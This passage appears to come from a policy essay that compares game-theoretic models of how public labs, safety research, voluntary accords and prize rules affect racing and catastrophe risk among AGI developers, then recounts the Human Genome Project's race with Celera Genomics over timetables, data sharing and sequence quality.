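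A restrained public lab's effect on the risk of disaster depends largely on whether it replaces a private lab or adds to the field. If it replaces one and keeps to the coordinated share, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If it instead joins three private labs, has no interest in the commercial prize, and brings a danger of its own, it would choose a research share of 0.33 percent. The private labs would keep their research shares at 50 percent, because their odds against each other would not change and their payoffs would not reward them for following the public lab's example. The risk would then rise from 75 to 76 percent.

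A public lab that publishes everything also falls well short of ideal open source, because the private labs still keep their own findings secret. Its publications bring all the private labs' arrival dates forward by similar amounts, so the labs still compete with the same odds. The main effect is to shorten the takeoff period, which leaves less time to learn about safety. Some of Gan's other calculations suggest that labs may also race harder. With $\kappa$ unchanged, labs choose 95 percent research when a full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months instead of 18, although Gan also adjusts the danger so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

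Publication could slow the race if the public lab gave away a finished system good enough to reduce what a private winner could charge. If this cut the prize from $3B$ to $B$, three private labs would devote 8.4 percent of their computing power to research, and the risk of disaster would be 49 percent. The race would slow only if the private labs expected the free system to arrive soon enough to compete with theirs.

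A public lab might instead publish only safety research. Gan finds that labs respond to safer technology by going faster. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and labs kept their old pace, the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs would raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan reads the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in a similar way. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so it leaves the model's racing hurdle unchanged. Audits could still push labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk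 would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would offset part of the gain by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

### How rivals respond to caution

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that can move resources between safety and speed, which Gan's labs cannot do, and its results depend on this assumption. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago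 Harris, 2026).

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A public computing facility could therefore reduce the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many, and it may increase the number of firms by letting newcomers in.

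Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety first would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, since competitors in this model slow down in response to credible restraint. Gan's model gives less reason for optimism about such an entrant, because competitors respond this way only if the prize is large enough.

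Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It models players whose activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and adding more makes them less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. A public project could therefore reduce the danger by being another player, but its good intentions would not restrain a more reckless rival.

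*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate $g$, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying at the threshold. If the risk of disaster from racing is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, they cannot sustain pacing. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

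This gives public safety research a larger role than it has in Gan's model. Take $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a constant hazard of 0.4 above the threshold. At $g = 0.5$ the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is below both, so the firms race. If public research raises $g$ to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The same hazard is now above both, so the firms pace. Gan's labs choose one pace for the whole period, so they use part of any safety gain to go faster, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can wait at the threshold as long as their rival does and race if it doesn't.

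When firms can respond to each other, information about rivals also has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. Teams in their model choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to see each other's progress to keep pacing. A firm that can hide new models until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival notices, and at intermediate risks pacing may survive only if the time between building and deploying a model is short. A secretive public lab would undermine this restraint, but a public body could support it by placing evaluators inside the labs and reporting what they find, without doing any capability research.

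Fudenberg and Koh expect a high enough risk to stop a race, whereas Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, finds that it makes no difference. Tan treats deployment as a real option, an investment that a player can make now or postpone. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model compactly. Let $A$ be the value of a working AGI, $q$ the probability that it is safe, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and $S$ the loser's share of the value. A player is indifferent between leading and following when

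$$(1-S)qA - (1-q)D - I = SqA - (1-q)D$$

The catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves a threshold of $A = I/((1-2S)q)$. With $I = 1$, $S = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, players rush to deploy once $A$ reaches about 1.6, whatever the size of $D$. But deployment is worth its risks only once $A$ reaches 4.2 if $D = 10$, or 29 if $D = 100$. Tan calls the range of $A$ between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

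Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back does not protect a player from its rival's mistakes. If a firm's only rival were a public lab that would never deploy an unsafe system, the firm could avoid the catastrophe by waiting, and $D$ would again affect its decision. Adding one reckless firm would restore the result. Tan also assumes that a race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players who have not yet started can sustain cooperation if a misaligned AGI would harm them more than being first would benefit them.

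*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they are waiting to learn from a rival's experiments. A public lab that tested systems and published the results would give firms more reason to wait. But firms become more likely to deploy early as their technologies become more alike, which could happen if they all built on the same public code.

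Slowing down does not always help, however. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy earns more, and whether slowing them down helps depends on how near the goal is. Suppose it is near and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Developers are collectively better off being safe if constant corner-cutting carries more than a 33 percent chance of disaster, but they adopt safe methods on their own only above 78 percent. Between those figures, a policy that rewards caution would help. Below 33 percent, developers in the model are collectively better off going fast, so a public project that slowed everyone down would do harm.

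### Changing what the winner gets

A government can also change how the prize is divided. In Tan's numerical example with $D = 10$, giving the loser 40 percent of the value instead of 10 percent raises the level at which players rush to deploy from 1.6 to 6.25. Deployment becomes worth the risk at exactly 6.25, so the suicide region disappears.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a related arrangement in which firms pledge to donate part of any enormous profit. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this pledge reduces enmity because losing is less bad. If the winner gives half its profit to causes that every firm values as much as its own earnings, enmity halves. When enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a capability advantage of 0.3 over its rival can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. A government could make such a pledge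 a condition of funding.

Sharing resources during the race can reduce the time left for safety research. In Kapelko's extension of Tan's model, labs that pool computing power and data are ready to deploy sooner. Kapelko proposes that a regulator arrange these deals, charge a fee equal to the expected damage from the lost time, and spend it on safety research. The scheme backfires if too much of that research also makes AI more capable. A public facility that provides free computing power would not collect this fee to fund safety research.

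Naudé and Dimitri (2020) study government prizes and procurement, treating the AGI race as a bidding contest. Bova and colleagues note that Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss safety. A model in which teams only bid for a prize can help a government predict how hard they will compete, but the government cannot use it to judge whether the extra effort is worth the danger.

Gan's equations can fill part of that gap. If a government prize for the winner raised $\Pi$ from $3B$ to $9B$, three racing labs would increase their research share from 50 to 95 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 81 percent. If the government instead offered contracts to every lab that finished, as Operation Warp Speed did with several vaccine makers, it would raise $B$. Contracts that tripled $B$ would lower the research share to 8.4 percent and the risk to 49 percent, because a lab would lose much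 less by coming second and more in a catastrophe.

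## The genome race: what each side did to the other's timetable

The race to sequence the human genome is one of the best-documented races between a public project and a private company. In the models, a new competitor can make its rivals spend more or less, and free public results can lower a firm's costs or eliminate its reward for winning. In the genome race, each side changed the other's timetable, though popular accounts mostly describe a fast company forcing a slow government project to hurry. The public project also eventually left the company with little to sell.

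### Two ways to sequence a genome

The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990 and aimed to work out the order of all 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led it, with the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust as its main partners. *Managing "Big Science"*, a case study by a professor of public administration, puts the cost of the American part at about $3 billion (Lambright, 2002). Most of that money went on maps, new technology and the genomes of simpler organisms. By the spring of 1998 the project had finished only about 4 percent of the human sequence, which made it look further behind than it was.

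Celera Genomics entered the race in May 1998 with at least $300 million from its parent company, Perkin-Elmer. Perkin-Elmer also owned Applied Biosystems, which made the sequencing machines that almost every genome laboratory used. Celera's president was Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist whose institute had been the first to sequence the whole genome of a living organism, a bacterium, in 1995. Venter promised a substantially complete human genome by 2001. Celera planned to release data every three months, but also to sell genomic information and software and to patent 200 to 300 genes. Newspapers compared its $300 million with the public project's $3 billion, although the $3 billion covered much besides human sequencing. Lambright found that the two sides spent about the same on their drafts.

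Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters of DNA at a time, so laboratories cut the DNA into short pieces, read them, and used the overlaps to put them back in order. Repeated sequences make this hard because two pieces can seem to overlap when they come from different chromosomes. About half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, compared with about 2 percent in bacteria.

Before sequencing the genome, the public laboratories divided it into fragments of about 150,000 letters, copied the fragments in bacteria and compared them to find their order along each chromosome. They used this map to choose fragments that overlapped only slightly, then broke each one into pieces of about 2,000 letters and sequenced the pieces. The computer then had to assemble only one fragment at a time, and the scientists already knew where each fragment belonged.

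Celera planned to skip the map and use the whole-genome shotgun method, in which a laboratory breaks up the entire genome at once and reads both ends of each piece. The laboratory knows roughly how long each piece is, so a computer can use the distance between the two ends to bridge the repeats. This was faster, but if the assembly failed, nobody would find out until late in the project.

Both methods require reading the genome several times over, because randomly chosen pieces leave gaps. Coverage is the average number of times a laboratory has read each letter. At a coverage of $c$, random reading misses about $e^{-c}$ of the genome, which is 17 percent at 1.75, 1.8 percent at 4 and 0.005 percent at 10. Closing the remaining gaps and correcting errors, which scientists call finishing, takes a lot of skilled manual work. *The Common Thread* (Sulston 2002), a memoir by the director of the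 Sanger Centre, puts finishing at half or more of the total cost. Unlike Celera, the public project intended to finish the genome.

### How the dates moved

| Date of the plan | Public draft due | Public finished sequence due | Celera's sequence due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | no draft planned | 2005 | |
| May 1998 | no draft planned | 2005 | 2001 |
| September 1998 | 2001 | 2003 | 2001 |
| March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 | 2001 |
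| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 | June 2000 |

At a press conference on 11 May 1998, Venter suggested that the public scientists leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. Two days later, the Wellcome Trust's scientific governors met to discuss the Sanger Centre's pending request to raise its share of the genome from a sixth to a third. Michael Morgan, the trust official responsible for the project, at first feared that the governors would see no point in paying for something a company was about to do. Sulston told them that the genome might otherwise come under commercial control, and the governors doubled the grant. Lambright puts the trust's enlarged support for the centre at $330 million, while Sulston gives a figure of £120 million for human sequencing up to the end of 2001.

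In June, a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on how Celera would affect the federal project. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome institute, could show that the project had met its targets on time and within budget, and Congress kept funding it. In September, Collins announced a new schedule, under which the public laboratories would produce a less accurate "working draft" of more than 90 percent of the genome by 2001 and finish the sequence in 2003.

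Five months later, the five largest public centres met in Houston, where Collins proposed having the draft ready by spring 2000. Robert Waterston, who ran the centre at Washington University in St. Louis, was reluctant. The existing approach had already finished about 15 percent of the genome and could finish half by the end of 2000. Waterston eventually agreed, and in March 1999 the NIH awarded $81.6 million over ten months to three university centres. The Department of Energy put $40 million into its own institute. The Wellcome Trust planned to give the Sanger Centre another $77 million over the next year, according to *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*, a news report from the British charity Progress Educational Trust.

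Celera practised on the fruit fly in 1999 and then turned to human DNA. In January 2000 it said it would stop at fourfold coverage instead of the planned tenfold, and in April it announced that its sequencing was complete. By then President Clinton wanted the two sides to stop quarrelling, and an official of the Department of Energy negotiated a truce. On 26 June 2000 Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced both drafts together. Their staff had picked a day when both leaders were free, and Sulston admits that neither side was quite ready. In February 2001 Celera published its paper in *Science* and the public project published its own in *Nature*. The public laboratories finished the sequence in April 2003, apart from stretches that existing methods could not read.

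### Why the public project sped up

Mark Guyer, a senior official at Collins's institute, told Time magazine in early 1999 that the working draft would not have happened without Celera's announcement. Guyer had little reason to flatter a rival, so his statement is good evidence that the announcement prompted the draft. It doesn't follow that Celera also brought forward the finished sequence.

The new sequencing machines are the main alternative explanation. Applied Biosystems completed the 3700 in January 1998, before Celera existed, and believed the machine would allow the public project to meet its 2005 deadline. Earlier machines ran DNA through slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare by hand. The 3700 used thin tubes, needed much less attention and worked several times faster. Public money had helped to create it. The US Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP* says that the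 department supported the pioneering work on the machine's optical system. Public laboratories would surely have bought the 3700 even without Celera.

Even so, Celera probably made the public project's laboratories buy the machines sooner and in larger numbers. Each machine cost $300,000. The Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, where Eric Lander wanted to produce as much draft sequence as possible, ordered 125. The Sanger Centre ordered 30, kept about 140 older machines running, and fell behind its targets for much of 1999. Lambright quotes Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, Tony White, as saying that by announcing Celera "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business". The company sold to both sides and stood to profit whoever won. Its instrument division reported sales of more than $1 billion in the following year. It could hardly keep up with orders, and each side complained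 that it was favouring the other.

The machines let the public laboratories work faster, but they were not the reason for putting a draft first, an idea older than Celera. Sulston recalls Waterston calculating in 1994 that their two centres and a third partner could sequence almost the whole genome to 99.9 percent accuracy in five years, starting in 1996, and finish it later. Each centre would need about $20 million a year. The Sanger Centre then asked its funders for £147.2 million over seven years to finish a third of the genome. The Wellcome Trust gave about £60 million for a sixth of the genome, and Britain's Medical Research Council gave £10 million. The NIH gave Waterston a quarter of what he had requested for the first year.

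The funders had reasons to wait. NIH reviewers thought a better method might appear within three years. Mike Dexter, who later became director of the Wellcome Trust, still believed in hindsight that some of the early money would have gone on outdated machines and expensive chemicals. Collins wanted the laboratories to first prove they could produce high-quality sequence, and paid for pilot projects that the NIH would review in 1998.

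Public scientists wanted to go faster three years before Celera, but their funders agreed only after a competitor had appeared. Some acceleration was likely in 1998 even without Celera, because costs had fallen, the pilot projects were up for review, and Collins had been discussing closer coordination with the centres' directors since December 1997.

Lambright nevertheless thinks competition was critical, because the crisis let Collins make changes that the NIH's culture might otherwise have prevented. The project had been a loose association of laboratories. Collins concentrated the money on a few, and five centres took on 85 percent of the sequencing. He checked their progress in a conference call every Friday. German, French and Japanese laboratories learned that they could keep their parts of the genome only if they kept pace. Lambright relied partly on interviews and correspondence with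 Collins, who had his own leadership to defend. But Sulston, who opposed some of the changes, describes them in much the same way.

Sulston concludes instead that Celera made little or no difference to when the sequence was finished, and that the public project might even have been better off without the distraction. He points out that the Sanger Centre received money in 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002, and had done so by May 2001 despite the disruption caused by the draft. He argues that the other large centres would also have pressed ahead without Celera.

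This is convincing about the scientists' ambition but less so about money. Someone had to pay for the other five sixths, and Sulston assumes that "a bit more funding would have come through". He had been much less confident in 1995, when the Medical Research Council asked what would happen if the Sanger Centre could afford only a sixth. He replied that the public was then unlikely to get large parts of the genome in the foreseeable future, though he was applying for a grant at the time and had a reason to stress the risk.

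The geneticist George Church and colleagues at Harvard compared the quality of the two published drafts and found them surprisingly similar. According to the Harvard Gazette's *In human genome race, competition spurred better science*, they also found that rivalry had spurred and improved a potentially sluggish public project. The drafts' similarity suggests that neither side had a large technical lead by 2001, but a comparison of quality is weak evidence about when a public draft would have appeared without Celera.

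Celera could also have stopped the public project altogether. Progress Educational Trust's *And the winner is* argues that without Celera the world would probably still have been waiting for the public results, but it also mentions a rumour that public funding almost stopped when the company appeared. In early 1999 the Department of Energy was negotiating to let Celera do part of the department's share of the work for free, until other leaders of the project objected. If the public laboratories had withdrawn, the finished sequence would have been harmed most, since Celera never meant to produce one. The Wellcome Trust made a withdrawal less likely. As a private charity it did not depend on Congress, and its representatives said that they would lead the public effort themselves if the NIH pulled out.

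### How many years the race saved

Celera plausibly saved between zero and two years on the finished sequence. The saving was zero if, as Sulston thought, new machines and rivalry among the public centres would have brought completion in 2003 anyway. It was two years if the project would otherwise have taken until 2005 and Celera deserves credit for the entire difference. About one year seems the best guess, assuming the NIH would have expanded its sequencing after the 1998 review, but more slowly than it did. Some commentators credited Celera with saving ten years, which is hard to believe because costs were falling and the faster machines were about to go on sale.

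Celera probably made a larger difference to the draft. Suppose that without Celera the genome would have been completed between 2003 and 2005, with about 90 percent available in unfinished form two years earlier. The draft would then have arrived between 2001 and 2003, so Celera would have brought it forward by roughly one to three years. Researchers gained less than this suggests, because the public laboratories were already releasing unfinished sequence every day, and someone looking for a particular gene might have found it long before the draft was complete.

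### How public data changed Celera's schedule

The public project also saved Celera time. *The sequence of the human genome* (Venter and colleagues, 2001) reports that the company made 27 million reads in nine months. This gave it 5.1-fold coverage, about half of what it had planned. It then added public sequence equal to 2.9-fold coverage of the regions that the public laboratories had reached. At the same pace, tenfold coverage would have taken another eight to nine months, and Celera would have had its draft in early 2001, still within its original target. Free public data may therefore have brought the draft forward by about three-quarters of a year and halved the company's sequencing work.

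This estimate assumes that Celera could have assembled the genome from its own data, which the public scientists doubted from the start. In June 1998 Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, told Congress that the shotgun method would leave 100,000 serious gaps. Celera's 2001 paper did not settle the question, because it contained no assembly of the company's data alone. For one assembly, Celera cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces and combined them with its own reads. For the other, it also used the public map to put the sequence in order, and it based its analysis of the genome on this version.

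In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston's *On the sequencing of the human genome* analysed how far Celera had relied on public data. Their main objection was that the pieces Celera had cut from the public sequence preserved the public project's assembly. In a stretch of 150,000 letters, random reads of 550 letters at 2.9-fold coverage would leave about 40 gaps. But 550-letter pieces cut from the same stretch after assembly, each starting 190 letters after the last, overlap by 360 letters and leave no gaps, so a computer can rebuild the whole stretch from them. Celera had also used public sequence to fill gaps later in the process.

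Gene Myers, an early advocate of the shotgun method who had joined Celera, replied with Venter and other colleagues that the public data had played little part in Celera's assembly. Sulston concedes that Celera's software would have lost some of the information in the cut-up pieces at the first step, but he says Myers and colleagues did not dispute the use of public data in the later steps. Phil Green, who had written the public project's assembly software, sided with the critics. He had stayed out of the consortium to keep his independence, though he had worked closely with Waterston for years.

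Celera later had a better answer to the charge that it depended on public data. It assembled the mouse genome from its own reads with improved software, and in 2001 it tried the same with its human data. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) describes the result and compares it with the nearly complete public sequence. According to *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004), Venter hoped that this would end the "whining" about public data. The new assembly was still not entirely independent, because it also used sequences from the ends of large DNA fragments grown in bacteria, and the Department of Energy had paid to produce such sequences.

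The 2004 paper suggests that Celera could probably have produced a usable draft without the public map. Sulston claimed that there would have been no draft without the public project, which is probably too strong if he meant that Celera's method could not work. But Celera made the assembly in the 2004 paper after its first paper, using better software, and its June 2000 draft probably did depend on public data.

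### The end of the data business

The public project's free data lowered Celera's costs but also reduced what customers had reason to pay for its database. Celera could add all the public data to its own, so its database was bound to be larger than the public one as long as the public sequence was incomplete. Most of that advantage would disappear once the public laboratories finished.

In late December 1999 the two sides discussed merging their data. Celera wanted sole commercial rights to the combined sequence for up to five years. According to Sulston, it also wanted the public laboratories to stop producing and releasing their own data once there was enough for a complete draft. Collins would accept six to twelve months, by which time the public project expected to have its own sequence ready for everyone. The talks failed. The public project would not stop, and Celera could not sell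 exclusive access for five years if a competitor was about to give away nearly the same thing.

Investors were slow to worry about this. Celera's shares rose from about $40 in autumn 1999 to $258 in January 2000, after the company announced that its database covered 90 percent of the genome. Celera's own reads, at only 1.75-fold coverage, accounted for 81 percent. The public data, which then covered about half the genome, filled about half of the remaining gap. Around the start of March, Celera's parent company raised almost $1 billion by selling new Celera shares at $225 each. Two weeks later, Clinton and Blair declared that the raw human sequence should be free to all researchers. Their statement did not change patent law, but early news reports suggested that it did, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

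Celera's plans for patents shrank too. In October 1999 it filed provisional patent applications on 6,500 genes, although it said it would pursue only a few hundred. By June 2000 Venter was talking about licensing a few dozen at most. Sulston credits the public release of so much sequence, but the US patent office had also tightened its guidelines.

Celera tried again to sell genome data, this time for the mouse. A consortium of companies, NIH institutes and the Wellcome Trust was releasing mouse data freely, and had reached threefold coverage by May 2001. In July Celera announced fivefold coverage. Some laboratories paid for access to Celera's data but said they were looking forward to the free finished version. In early 2002 Celera's parent company moved it from selling genomic information to developing drugs, and Venter left. Lambright says the public project's progress and early release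 of data may have contributed to the change of business. In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions to its genome data and gave its sequences to the public databases.

Free public data helped destroy the commercial value of Celera's genome data, but it came too late to slow the company's sequencing. During the race, the prospect of a free alternative gave Celera a reason to finish early and sell what it could.

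### A private entrant in a public race

Celera joined the genome race eight years after the public project began, which is the reverse of a government joining a private race. In the late 1980s the scientist Walter Gilbert tried to start a company to sequence the genome but couldn't find investors. Celera found them only after public research had contributed to faster machines, better ways of copying DNA and the first maps. The history therefore gives little idea of whether private firms would have tried to sequence the genome without government involvement, or how quickly they would have done it.

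The public scientists could respond to Celera within months because they already had trained staff, large laboratories and a method that worked. A new public entrant would have to build these while its rivals kept working, and might take years to compete seriously. Celera's investors knew from the start that free data were coming. A firm that had built a profitable business before the government entered the race would have more to lose, and might fight harder or leave sooner.

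The closest thing to a test of how a company reacts to a public competitor came in March 1999, when the public project moved the target date for its draft up to spring 2000. Celera was then aiming for 2001. It announced its draft on the same day as the public project, with about half the coverage it had planned. Celera may have hurried because a rival was about to overtake it. It may also have needed less data of its own because the public laboratories were releasing so much. The public project's acceleration increased both the competition and the supply of free data, so the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed to Celera's speed.

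## The genome race: openness, data quality and donors' consent

The public project settled its rules on sharing data two years before it had a rival. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda at the Wellcome Trust's invitation and agreed on what became the Bermuda Principles. Large laboratories would post every assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters on their own websites, preferably daily. They would send each stretch to public databases, such as GenBank in the United States, as soon as they had finished and annotated it. They would not try to patent raw sequence whose function nobody knew.

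### Why the public laboratories published every day

American funders had previously given scientists six months to release their data. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the change to Sulston and Waterston, who had shared data this way while sequencing a nematode worm. Their reasons were mainly practical, since sharing let laboratories in different countries catch each other's errors and avoid sequencing the same region twice.

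In human genetics, daily release of data also stopped companies from patenting a gene fragment just because they had sequenced it first. It also prevented the large laboratories, which received most of the public money, from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it.

Maynard Olson boycotted the meeting. He thought scientists needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a sequencing machine was working properly. Venter, who then ran a non-profit institute, also objected to imposing daily release on every laboratory. According to the official record, the vote was unanimous, but Olson doubts that the principles had even majority support.

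The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the Human Genome Project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants. Other governments had less say over when data was released. Germany had planned to give eight chemical and drug companies three months' privileged access to its data. In March 1997, Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who led the Department of Energy's part of the project, warned the German research ministry that this would put Germany outside the project. By the next year's meeting, the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the arrangement.

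Many laboratories did not meet the standard of daily data release. A month before the Bermuda meeting, even Sulston's Sanger Centre was posting its data weekly. In 1997 some public laboratories released data only every three months because of technical problems, the same interval Celera promised a year later.

### The failed talks and the Clinton–Blair statement

When public scientists complained that Celera's planned quarterly releases broke with the Bermuda Principles, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes him as saying that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", but Celera never made the quarterly releases.

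Control of the data was also the main obstacle when the two sides discussed joining forces in December 1999. Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights for years and would not let other companies repackage and resell the combined sequence. Paul Gilman, a Celera executive, told Nature in March 2000 that the company had offered to put its data in GenBank if users agreed not to compete with it. He said the public side replied that its international agreements did not allow such a condition.

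The public project nearly put a condition on the use of its own data. Tim Hubbard of the Sanger Centre proposed a licence modelled on those used for free software. Anyone could use the public sequence and sell products based on it, but nobody who passed on a version could restrict what others did with it. The Wellcome Trust drafted the licence. Sulston recalls that the managers of the public databases objected, partly because foreign scientists who had fought their own governments over the Bermuda Principles would feel betrayed. The project dropped the idea.

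On 28 February 2000, the four public negotiators sent Venter a confidential letter that listed their disagreements and asked for an answer by 6 March. The Wellcome Trust released it to the press a day before the deadline. Sulston had expected the letter to win people over, but Celera's leaders denounced the leak, and biotechnology shares began to fall.

A week later, on 14 March, Clinton and Blair called for "raw fundamental data on the human genome" to be freely available to scientists everywhere. The timing made this look like a response to the quarrel, but Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, denied any connection, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Clinton and Blair make human genome plea*. Sulston says the Wellcome Trust's director had started lobbying for such a statement more than a year earlier.

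The statement explicitly supported intellectual property, but after a White House briefing that morning, CBS Radio News reported that the two leaders had agreed to ban patents on individual genes. Bioprocess Online's *Setting Free the Genes* (2000) reported that Celera's shares lost nearly 20 percent of their value, even though the company said its policy already agreed with the statement. Ten biotechnology companies together lost $30 billion in a day. Lane and Collins corrected the mistake at lunchtime, and the wider market soon recovered, but genomics shares stayed well below their peak for some time.

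Celera kept its restrictions on access after the statement. The market's reaction suggests that investors expected patents to earn Celera a lot of money. A mistaken report about patents could hardly have done so much damage if they had expected the company to earn its money from software and a few hundred well-understood genes.

### An exception for Celera's paper

Celera also wanted scientific credit for its sequence, which meant publishing in a leading journal. *Science* normally required authors to deposit such data in a public databank and release them on publication, but for Celera's 2001 paper, it let the company keep the sequence on its own website.

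Academic scientists could download up to one million letters a week from Celera's database for free, while commercial users had to pay, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*. California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* lists further terms. Academics had to promise not to pass the data to competing database companies, but they could publish and patent whatever they discovered. They could get the whole genome on disc if a senior university official also signed the request. Scientists at companies could look at the data for free but not use them commercially. *Science* kept a complete copy in case Celera broke the agreement.

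At a million letters a week, downloading the whole genome would take more than 57 years. The limit hardly affected biologists studying one gene, but it seriously hindered anyone who wanted to compare large stretches of DNA by computer. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik (2000) that the deal was bad for bioinformatics "but palatable for single gene biology". Later statistical work linked Celera's restrictions to less follow-up research.

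Bruce Alberts, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wavered over the deal. In March 2000 he and the president of Britain's Royal Society had declared that all researchers must have free, unrestricted access to the full genome. In December he supported the deal because it might encourage other companies to share data, but then said that its terms for private scientists looked unworkable. Donald Kennedy, editor of *Science*, maintained that the deal satisfied the journal's policy because other scientists could check Celera's conclusions. He later called the deal "an aberration" when Russo interviewed him for *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, but would not rule out doing it again.

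### Whether rivalry made the data more open

Celera's arrival made the public project more committed to daily data release, a policy its own scientists had argued over. In June 1998 Collins told Congress that Celera's promise to release data was not binding, because its shareholders might change their minds. Daily release had become one of the best arguments for having a public project. Waterston doubts that the Bermuda Principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

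The policy itself changed less. The project had extended it to the mouse genome a few months before Celera's launch, and in 2000 extended it again to data from the whole-genome shotgun method. Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that the project could have released data less often than daily and still been more open than Celera. In the 1999 talks, Collins was willing to give Celera temporary commercial protection for a merged sequence. Rivalry therefore strengthened the public side's commitment to openness, but also gave its leaders a reason to compromise.

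Public openness did little to change Celera's terms for human data during the race. The company offered more open terms for the fruit fly genome, which it sequenced together with a public project led by the biologist Gerald Rubin. Rubin held Celera to an agreement to put the fly sequence in the public databases on publication. When a notice forbidding redistribution appeared with the data, he had it removed within two days. Celera probably accepted these terms because the fly genome had much less commercial value than the human genome and the collaboration gave its method a convincing test.

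Openness appealed more to companies that wanted to use genetic data than to those that wanted to sell it. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would pay for a free collection of gene fragments, because it feared that other firms' patents would obstruct its research. Waterston's laboratory did the sequencing and released the fragments within 48 hours.

After Celera said it would sell a catalogue of genetic differences between people, ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up the SNP Consortium in April 1999 to produce a free one. The trust contributed $14 million and each company $3 million, and public laboratories, including the Sanger Centre, did the work. The companies could share the cost of data they all needed because they competed to sell medicines, not data.

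### Draft and finished sequence

The public project had also set its quality standards before Celera appeared. At the 1997 Bermuda meeting, scientists defined finished sequence as 99.99 percent accurate, or no more than one error in 10,000 letters. They wanted no gaps but would accept one in every 250,000 letters. Over 3 billion letters, these limits would allow 300,000 errors and 12,000 gaps.

The laboratories could produce much better sequences when they had time. In December 1999 they published chromosome 22, the first human chromosome they had finished. It had 11 gaps in about 33.5 million letters, while the standard would have allowed 134. These figures exclude the chromosome's short arm, which consists almost entirely of repeated sequences that no method could reliably put in order.

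For the draft, the laboratories typically read each fragment of DNA about four times and left the finishing for later. Random reading at that depth leaves about 20 gaps in a fragment of 150,000 letters. The letters in the draft were still around 99.99 percent accurate, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, but the sequence was in many short pieces, often in an unknown order.

Putting the pieces together was difficult enough to endanger the draft. David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, recalls in Gitschier's *Life, the Universe, and Everything* that both of the project's attempts at assembly were failing. Haussler's group had no funding or instructions to solve the problem, but his student Jim Kent, working so hard that he had to ice his wrists, wrote a program that solved it by combining 13 types of data.

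The public draft covered 94 percent of the genome, almost twice the share Waterston had expected to finish by the end of 2000 under the old plan, but it was much more fragmented.

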